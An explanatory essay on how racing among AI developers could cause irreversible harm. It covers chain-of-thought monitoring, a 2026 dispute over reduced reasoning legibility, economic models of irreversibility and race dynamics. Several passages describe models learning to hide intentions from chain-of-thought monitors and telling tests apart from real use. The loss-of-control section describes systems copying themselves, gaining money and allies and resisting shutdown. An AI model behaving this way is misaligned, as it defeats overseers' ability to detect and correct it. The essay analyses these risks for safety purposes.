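# How racing to deploy AI could cause irreversible harm, and what changes when AI systems become less transparent

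## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete with one another, and since at least 2023 researchers in AI safety have warned that this competition could end in harm that nobody can undo. Their warning joins a claim about business rivalry to claims about how mistakes become permanent and how hard it is to see inside an AI system. Written out in steps, it has four premises and a conclusion:

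1. Competition makes developers release powerful AI systems sooner, and with weaker safeguards, than they would choose together. (A safeguard is any test, limit, monitor or rule that serves to prevent an AI system from causing harm or to stop it once it does.)
2. Some of the harms such systems can cause are irreversible: past a certain point, nobody can undo them at any acceptable cost.
3. People can prevent or limit a harm only if someone notices it before that point.
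4. AI systems are becoming harder to read, and this delays notice.

Therefore, racing without safeguards carries a risk that later correction cannot repair.

The claim about competition concerns incentives, so an economist could test it without knowing how a language model works. The claims about irreversibility and timely notice concern the world in general and apply to chemical plants as much as to software. Only the claim about readability concerns the technology itself, so the next generation of models could make it more or less true.

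Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If competition had no effect on safeguards, a developer without rivals could still make an irreversible mistake, but ending the race would do nothing to prevent it. If every harm were reversible, racing could still do damage, perhaps terrible damage, but people could learn from each failure and do better the next time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes this distinction for the most extreme harms. Humanity can eventually recover from what the paper calls a catastrophe, even one that affects about a tenth of the world's population, but an existential disaster leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. The argument doesn't require a harm that extreme, because a harm can be permanent and still fall far short of ending civilisation.

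The premise about notice has exceptions, because some safeguards work with nobody watching. An AI system without access to a bank account cannot empty it, whether or not anyone sees it try. So the premise covers only the harms that get past such barriers. It also matters who notices, since an outside researcher who spots a problem but has no power to stop it does not help much.

The premise about readability contains two claims, that AI systems are getting harder to read and that this slows detection. The second could be false even if the first is true, because a monitor that watches only a system's actions might catch just as much. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers measure "uplift", the gain in a monitor's performance when it can read a system's written reasoning as well as see its actions. If the uplift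 were zero, losing the written reasoning would not make detection worse.

The premise also doesn't require AI systems to behave worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than the one before it (roughly, more likely to stay within the limits set for it) but also harder to monitor. This combination can increase undetected misbehaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model misbehaves in 10 out of every 10,000 tasks and its monitor misses one case in ten, leaving one undetected. If a new model misbehaves in only 5 but its monitor misses two cases in five, two go undetected. Undetected misbehaviour has doubled even though total misbehaviour has halved. With a small enough drop in detection, undetected misbehaviour would fall instead, so the direction of the net effect has to be measured.

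Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a risk exists, not how large it is. They also leave open whether going slower would be better, since delay has downsides too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly to be that people will need them to defend against the dangers that other AI systems pose, though his essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), is largely a plea for caution.

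### How developers train, test and release a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, each passing numbers to the next. The *weights* are the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another. An algorithm sets them during training, rather than a programmer. The network processes an example, and the algorithm measures how far the output was from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the first stage, pre-training, as running through billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

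Pre-training produces a model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training the developer refines it, partly with further examples of the work it should do and partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The result is a set of weights that contains everything the model can do, but nobody can read a list of rules from it. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". This lack of readable rules is the oldest sense in which AI systems are hard to understand, and it long predates the developments of 2026.

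Inspecting a model's weights reveals so little that developers learn what the model does mostly by trying it out. They run evaluations, which are standard tests of what the model can do, including dangerous things such as assisting a cyberattack. They also employ red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. This testing takes time, which a company in a race is short of, and Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and more time alone would not solve this problem.

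"Release" sounds like a single event, but there are several thresholds, and they differ in how easily the developer can step back.

- *Internal deployment.* The company puts the model to work in its own offices, often with no outsider aware of it. Harm can begin here, before any customer has seen the product.
- *Closed-weight release.* Customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on computers under the developer's control. The developer can still change the model or switch it off.
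- *Open-weight release.* Anyone can download the weights. The developer cannot recall them, other people can strip out the safeguards more easily, and the model then runs where nobody monitors it.

An open-weight release is therefore irreversible, whether or not it causes harm. A developer can still correct a closed-weight release if someone discovers the problem in time.

### Agents and chains of thought

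An AI *agent* is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser, memory and the controls of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to decide whether to act on it. An agent can act on a bad idea itself, which removes the chance for a person to object first. Bengio and colleagues also argue in their 2026 report that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage.

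The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes for itself while it works on a problem, before it answers or acts. The 2026 report illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and confidently defended that answer. A model with one wrote out several candidates, including a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared them with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Unlike the first model's answer and rationalisation, this longer text lets a reader see what the model considered and where it might have gone wrong.

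Kahn (2026) explains in *Fortune* that a reasoning model writes its intermediate steps to a kind of scratch pad, and that this text then goes back through the network's layers to produce the next step. Long reasoning has to pass through the scratch pad, where an observer can read it. If an agent's text contains a plan to get around a restriction, a monitor, which may be another AI model, has a chance to raise an alarm before the agent acts.

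A model's *monitorability* is the extent to which an observer can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought and actions. Pachocki sees reason to expect the chain of thought to be informative if training rewards or penalises only the result of the reasoning, because the model then gains nothing directly by keeping bad intentions out of the text. Davies and Bearman point out that if developers instead penalise particular content in the chain of thought, training pushes the model to hide its intentions without changing the underlying behaviour.

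Even an undistorted chain of thought records only part of a model's reasoning, because each pass through the layers does some work that never turns into words. This unreadable portion can grow or shrink, which changes how much a model can do without writing anything down.

### Two things that people call transparency

Writers on AI use "transparency" in two senses. The first is whether people, including the developer's own staff, can read what a model is doing. The second is whether a company tells outsiders what it knows. One can exist without the other, since a developer might publish nothing about a readable model, or might announce that its model has become harder to read, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The argument's premise about technology concerns the first sense. Disclosure matters elsewhere in the argument because it determines who besides the developer can notice a problem.

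AI companies disclosed little about their models before the events of 2026. Bengio and colleagues found in February that the public and policymakers knew little about how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least of all about models used only inside the companies. They acknowledge that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the field of AI agents also generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now commit to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

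Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about monitorability. They looked for five indicators: outside access to the chain of thought, how legible it is, how faithfully it reflects the model's computation, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and uplift. No developer reported all five, but at least one developer reported each, which suggests the measurements are possible. The disclosures were voluntary and came mostly from private tests that outsiders could not easily repeat.

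The two properties also conflict. An outsider who wants to check a developer's claims about readability needs the raw chain of thought, but rivals could use that text to train their own models, which gives the developer a commercial reason to hide it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to protect it from pressure to clean it up, since a company will want to make any text its customers see presentable. On his account, hiding the text helped keep it faithful to the model's reasoning. That may well be right, but it leaves outsiders relying on the company's word.

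Competition also affects how readable models' reasoning is. Davies and Bearman expect that a developer could gain speed and capability by letting models reason without text. In their view, most developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to give up those gains without some assurance that competitors will do the same. They hope that shared disclosure would provide that assurance, but concede that the evidence so far is mixed, since OpenAI's candour about GPT-6 Astra drew heavy criticism and the company released the model anyway.

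### From the 2023 warning to the dispute of September 2026

Most of the argument had appeared three years earlier in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper with 24 authors. It warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and described two routes to it. In the first, a developer trying to win the race neglects expensive safety testing and human oversight, and so builds a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Such a system might copy itself across computers around the world or exploit security flaws, and people might then be unable to stop it. In the second, people hand over control themselves, even if no system is hostile. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries may have to let it make more and more decisions and cut back on human checking,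 or lose out to competitors that do.

The paper recommended that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also recommended that governments require registration of frontier systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which are all forms of disclosure. It listed opacity among the research problems, stating that "AI decision-making is opaque" and that people could test large models only by trial and error. It did not suggest that competition might make AI systems *less* readable than they already were. They had little readability to lose at that point, because models that write out long chains of thought had not yet reached the public. Pachocki dates the first internal results that gave OpenAI confidence in such models to the middle of that same year.

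In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the readable chain of thought a new opportunity for safety. They warned that monitoring it would still miss some misbehaviour and that this readability may be fragile, and they recommended that developers consider how their own decisions affect it. Those named on the paper include people from competing companies and critics of those companies, among them Pachocki, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

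Fourteen months later these three were arguing in public. At the start of September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra with a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. TNW quotes Pachocki's reply of 2 September: "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He and his colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI also said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company had not intended this.

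Pachocki's phrase adds an idea to those in the 2023 paper. On the most natural reading, he feared that rivals would *believe* OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for an advantage and would then do the same, so a rumour could start the race. His critics had a similar fear. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might copy and extend until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

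Four days after that reply, Pachocki published the essay in which he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI announced in a second post the same day that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to TNW's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) still insisted in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutiny.

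The two sides agreed that a race away from readable reasoning would be bad and that it could happen. They disagreed about what was making models harder to read. Pachocki expected monitoring to become more difficult even without changes in design, partly because models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. If he is right, a rule against particular designs would slow the loss of readability but not stop it, and developers would also need ways to monitor a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

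## What makes a harm from AI hard to reverse

When a monitor misses an AI system's misbehaviour, the mistake matters little if people can repair the damage afterwards. Models' reasoning is getting harder to read, and how much that matters therefore depends on which harms people cannot repair.

In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, the economists Fisher and Krutilla (1983) judge whether a choice about wilderness or endangered species is irreversible by asking whether anyone can repair its consequences. Without such a test, the word would apply to every choice, since nobody can go back in time and choose differently. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less next month, so the error is effectively reversible. One who builds too large a factory cannot easily turn it back into money and has to live with the mistake for years. Even so, one surplus factory hardly matters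 to the economy as a whole, and Fisher and Krutilla compare it to the death of one animal in a healthy population. The loss of the last breeding pair is far graver, because the genetic information needed to bring the species back disappears with it.

Some harms can be repaired in principle, but the repair would take too long or cost too much. An old forest may need centuries to grow back after loggers clear it. Engineers can remove a dam, but the sediment that settled behind it will have changed the valley. How reversible a harm is therefore depends on how much people can restore, how many people share the loss, and how much time and money the repair takes.

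Fisher and Krutilla also show that one option can leave more later choices open than another. A government that protects the geysers of Yellowstone can still decide later to use their heat for electricity by repealing the law that protects them. If it builds the power plants first, they will eventually lower the underground pressure until the geysers stop, and the government cannot restart them. A developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position. It can keep them private this year and publish them next year, but once it has published them it cannot make them private again.

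### Deaths and copies

Death is the clearest irreversible harm, and AI systems have already caused deaths. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Grey and Segerie, the AI Incident Database documents over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including other crashes of autonomous cars. The victim of a fatal crash cannot recover, but the harm is small enough in scale that everyone else can learn from it and change the car or the rules.

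Deaths on the scale of a pandemic, for instance from a pathogen that someone designed with an AI system's help, are a forecast, and even they need not end civilisation. Grey and Segerie note that the Black Death killed a third of Europe and the 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, and that humanity recovered both times. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a claim of extinction needs separate support. Because people live across the globe in very different circumstances, one would have to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail everywhere. They divide the path to extinction into steps, from a hazardous use of AI through its spread to the failure of recovery, and ask for separate evidence for each. A test in which a model gives an attacker useful help is evidence for one early step but doesn't settle whether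 the later ones would follow.

Releasing a model's weights is also hard to reverse, because the weights are files that can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. Once strangers have downloaded them, the developer can ask for their deletion, and a court might order it, but neither can search every private disk, and a single surviving copy is enough to make more. If researchers find a year later that the model can help with something dangerous, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

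Theft has the same effect, though no one at the company chose it. In early 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them on a public internet forum. In their 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to require that exceptionally capable models have security that could withstand state-level hackers.

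Model weights can be copied irrevocably, and this happens routinely when developers publish them. The copying does no harm if the model can't do anything dangerous, and a copy may become less dangerous as defences improve. But a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be worse than the tests suggested. A large disaster caused using copied weights is still only a prediction.

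### Dependence and entrenched power

An institution usually becomes dependent on an AI system gradually. At first, the people who used to do the work are still employed there and could take it back. Later some of them retire, and nobody trains successors because the jobs no longer exist. Other organisations adjust their deadlines and procedures to the system's speed. By then, switching the system off means rebuilding a workforce while the work goes undone. Fisher and Krutilla saw a similar loss in dying crafts, where the knowledge needed to start again disappears with the last people who have it.

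*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses secondary schools as an example of how dependence on AI could become hard to reverse. Once pupils and teachers rely on large language models, schools may be unable to give them up, even if the models turn out to make pupils learn less. The paper presents this only as a possibility. Examples of dependence on older technologies are easy to find, but the claim that dependence on AI will become irreversible is a forecast.

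Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a loss of human influence becomes permanent only when no realistic means of restoring it remains. Handing decisions to AI systems can be reversed as long as people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. On this view, a hospital that runs on AI but regularly practises working without it is in a much better position than one that has let its old procedures lapse, even though the two would look alike on an ordinary day.

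Sometimes people know how to reverse a harm, but someone powerful prevents them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups with a stake in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later attempts to control it. This mild form of entrenchment, familiar from many industries, makes correction slower and more expensive, but a determined majority can still overcome it.

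In an extreme forecast, Grey and Segerie describe AI surveillance that enables authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A regime that relies on human soldiers and officials can fall when enough of them refuse orders. If AI systems did that work, one of the ordinary ways that bad governments end would disappear. Grey and Segerie also list a less violent possibility, in which AI locks in today's moral and political views before people can improve on them. It's hard to say how people living under those views would recognise the problem, because they would mostly share them.

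### Loss of control

The remaining way a harm can become hard to reverse is that people can no longer correct the AI system itself. For that to happen, every way of stopping the system has to fail. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system might copy itself across the world's computers. They also wrote that it could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form coalitions with humans and other AI systems. If the system has copies elsewhere, unplugging one machine achieves little, and with money it can buy more computing power. Its allies would argue against a shutdown or quietly fail to carry it out.

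A capable system might seek more resources and continued operation without being hostile, simply to finish its task, because both are useful for many goals. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this reasoning but point out that this does not mean every capable system will seek power or resist intervention. Much depends on the system's objective and the constraints around it.

People could also be unable to correct a system that doesn't resist correction, if it acts faster than they can respond. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers and governments can evaluate, monitor and interrupt. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that a widening gap would not prove control to be inadequate, since existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

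Computer worms are a precedent for part of this route, because they show that software can spread beyond its author's control, but there is no precedent for permanently losing control of an AI system. When a system exceeds its limits and its developer then shuts it down, the incident is evidence both that systems can get out of bounds and that correction still works. Sienicki and Sienicki note that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

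They also separate three outcomes that writers often treat as one: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last is the hardest to notice in time, because it needn't begin with a disaster and people could survive and even prosper under it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out when someone facing a possibly irreversible harm should wait. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who treat the average forecast as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

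A small example with invented numbers shows why. An AI system is dangerous with probability 0.1 and safe with probability 0.9. In each of two periods it yields 10 if it is safe and loses 80 if it is dangerous, and a gain tomorrow counts as much as a gain today. Here is what each course of action is worth:

| Course of action | Total if safe | Total if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
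| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 | −160 | 2 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Deploy now, withdraw after one period if dangerous | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then deploy | 10 | −80 | 1 |

The expected value weights each total by its probability, so deploying irreversibly is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 160 = 2. Waiting to learn whether the system is safe is worth much more, at 9. But if the developer learns nothing while waiting, it faces the same gamble a period later and has lost a period's use of a system that was probably safe. Waiting is then worth only 1, so deploying at once is better, even though it is irreversible. Irreversibility therefore favours waiting only if the developer can learn something by waiting. Cost-benefit guidance from the OECD, the economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise says that uncertainty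 and irreversibility change the decision rule only where there is also an opportunity to learn.

If the system can be withdrawn, and someone detects the danger by the end of the first period, deploying now is worth 10, slightly more than waiting. Suppose, though, that withdrawing the dangerous system causes a loss of its own. If that loss is 10, deploying now is worth 9, the same as waiting to learn. If it is 80, it equals the loss that withdrawal prevents, and deploying now is worth 2, the same as if withdrawal were impossible. Irreversible harm is therefore the extreme case on a scale of how much is lost in undoing a harm, and the case for waiting grows stronger as that loss increases.

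*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists also call the version in these papers "quasi-option value". Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the difference between the value of waiting when one will learn and the value of waiting when one won't, which here is 9 − 1 = 8. They were correcting another economist, who had confused it with the net advantage of waiting over acting, which here is 9 − 2 = 7. That net advantage can be negative, although option value never can. If the chance of danger were 0.05, for example, deploying irrevocably would be worth 11 and waiting to learn only 9.5. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher making the same point, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs in the usual way.

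Learning costs money, and a test programme that showed the developer the truth would be worth at most 7. It may also be impossible to learn without acting. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, a company finds out whether there is oil off the coast of California by drilling. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. AI raises both kinds of question. A laboratory can test whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice before anyone uses it, but it can hardly find out what ten years of AI tutoring do to children unless some children have AI tutors.

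If a developer can learn whether a system is safe only by deploying it, the case for limited deployment becomes stronger, but how much stronger depends on how large the trial has to be. Suppose that deploying the system in a tenth of the market shows for certain whether it is safe, and that this deployment cannot be withdrawn. If the system is safe, the developer gains 1 in the first period and 10 in the second. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 8 in each period. The trial is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 16 = 8.3, which is far better than irrevocable deployment everywhere and not much worse than learning without any deployment. If the trial had to cover half the market, it would be worth only 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 80 = 5.5.

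These sums simply add gains and losses together. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But that preference can fail to hold when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the developer that waits has the same freedom to choose in the second period as in the first. David Collingridge, who studied how societies govern technology, thought this was rare. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what others came to call the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a young technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. He illustrated this with the car. In 1908 a government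 could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, other technologies had grown up around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to neglected parts of Collingridge's work. He thought that competition between firms or nations makes a technology harder to correct, because rivals put their effort into improving the same design and stop exploring alternatives. He also listed features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its long and expensive training runs, has most of them.

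Collingridge doubted that better prediction could solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition of such a decision: people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it imposes only small costs, which they can remove quickly and at little expense. A closed-weight release to a few customers comes much closer to meeting this definition than an open-weight release does.

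Croy objects to this advice because keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Knowing that mistakes will happen doesn't justify an expensive precaution, because the mistakes may be trivial. Croy adds that a less flexible course can be just as reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. He would settle for some easily corrected options among those under development.

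Croy's objection is sound, but it is weaker in the case of AI than it might seem. One can know that nobody can recall a model's published weights without predicting the model's effects. Judging whether reversibility is worth what must be given up for it does require prediction, since in the two-period example that depended on the chance of danger and the size of the loss. But Croy himself argues that people are seldom completely ignorant, since they usually know something about a new technology's dangers and learn more over time.

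### Adopting a technology that may turn out badly

Acemoglu and Lensman build this gradual learning into a model of an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Each of these sectors also has some chance of being unable to switch back.

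Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they put the chance at about 8%, and after 40 years at about 3%.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

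*extra output per year > μ × λ × η × L*

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would then arrive. Their product is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet. It starts at 1% in the example. The probability that the sector cannot switch back is η, and L is the discounted total of its future losses in that case. Irreversibility is the only reason for caution in the model. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive, whatever the chance of disaster.

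Since μ falls with time, it is best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage of one to five times a sector's output and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

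A better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could cause exceeds its own output. The damage grows with the technology's capability, so there is more to lose. Faster growth also puts a larger share of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay at the start gives up little of the total. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

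The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not a timetable. The starting belief of 20%, for instance, is the median answer AI experts gave in a survey about existential risk, doubled to allow for lesser misuses. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are. They also assume that people learn at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, reasoning that many misuses become apparent without widespread adoption. If learning required use, there would be more reason to experiment early in a few places, as with the trial in a tenth of the market. If regulation could prevent the misuse, faster adoption could be best.

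Another limit of the model is its assumption that the new technology improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone adopts it. The result therefore concerns how widely society should use AI at each stage, and it does not settle how fast frontier developers should build more capable systems.

When Acemoglu and Lensman replace the planner with private firms, the firms adopt too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a sector that should be among the last to adopt might be among the first. A separate tax for each sector could fully correct both problems. Barring the most dangerous sectors from adopting until the risk has fallen would be better than leaving firms alone, but generally not optimal. Both policies would require a regulator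 to have some idea of where the damage would occur. The model has a single representative firm in each sector, so its firms adopt too early even without competitors.

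## Why competing developers move faster than they would choose together

Competition gives a developer another reason to hurry, because a developer that waits may lose its place to one that doesn't. Developers move too fast in this sense when each chooses a higher speed for itself than they would all choose in a joint, binding decision. Several researchers have modeled this gap. Their models rest on assumptions rather than on records of what AI companies have done, but they show what would have to be true for the gap to exist, and in one model there is sometimes no gap.

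### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

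Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some number *m*. A team gains little by dropping its precautions when *m* is large, because capability mostly decides the race, but it can win by dropping them when *m* is small.

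Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/*m*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

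*s × e / m = 1 / n*, which gives *s = m / (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. When every team follows this rule, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With *m* = 1, five teams and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Each team has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a one-in-five chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If a common rule made all five choose complete safety, the same team would still win, but each team's expected payoff would be 0.2, five times as high. Without such a rule, a team that becomes more careful by itself only lowers its own expected payoff. The model doesn't assume that teams are indifferent to disaster, since the winner loses everything if one occurs.

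Under the formula, the safety level would rise if there were fewer teams, less enmity, or a technology that gave recklessness less of an advantage. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the safety level reaches 1 and the race does no harm.

### When knowing a rival's strength makes things worse

In this model, knowing where they stand usually doesn't make teams behave more sensibly. If everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by *d*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's level is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s − d* to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back only if *s* is no higher than *d/e*, so the leader picks *d/e*. A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) will choose a safety level of just 0.2, however capable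 it is.

A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. It takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, *m* = 2 | Enmity 0.5, *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
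| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, and the paper reports this as a general result. Public information is more dangerous than private information between bitter rivals, but private information can be more dangerous when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams always increases the danger when nobody knows anything or when everything is public. With private information and a large *m*, though, adding teams reduces the danger because it makes a weak winner less likely.

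The main weakness of the model is that all teams choose once, at the same time, so no team can respond when a rival drops a precaution, or promise to be careful as long as the others are. Precautions in the model also do nothing except slow a team down, whereas a real developer might find that a more reliable AI system is also a better product. Because the model doesn't represent time, it can't be used to estimate how much faster a race goes than its participants would like.

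### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the difference in months by modeling three developers during a "takeoff period". This period starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on improving its models' capabilities. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers use the rest. Total computing power doubles every six months regardless of these choices, so a developer that slows down reaches the later stages with more of it. Halving the capabilities share from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

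The danger at any moment is again a hazard rate, this time per month:

*hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)*

*F* is the capability of the most advanced model on a scale from 0 to 1, and *speed* is how fast *F* is rising. The term *h(F)* is the *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The term *k(F) × speed* is the *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. If a developer pauses capability research, the step hazard disappears at once, while the state hazard remains but shrinks as safety research continues.

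Hazards add up over time. At 1% a month, the cumulative hazard *H* after a year is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e^(−H)*, or about 11%.

Delay therefore has two opposite effects. Developers reach each capability level knowing more about safety, but they spend longer exposed to the models they already have. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. It can be negative, in which case slowing down adds risk. In the main example it is positive but shrinks as developers slow down, because the early months of delay remove the most danger. Developers keep slowing down until the value of another month falls to the lowest level they will accept, which Gan calls the *hurdle*.

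Under a common rule, all the developers wait together and the only cost to them is that their rewards come later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, they accept any month that reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer requires far more:

*hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

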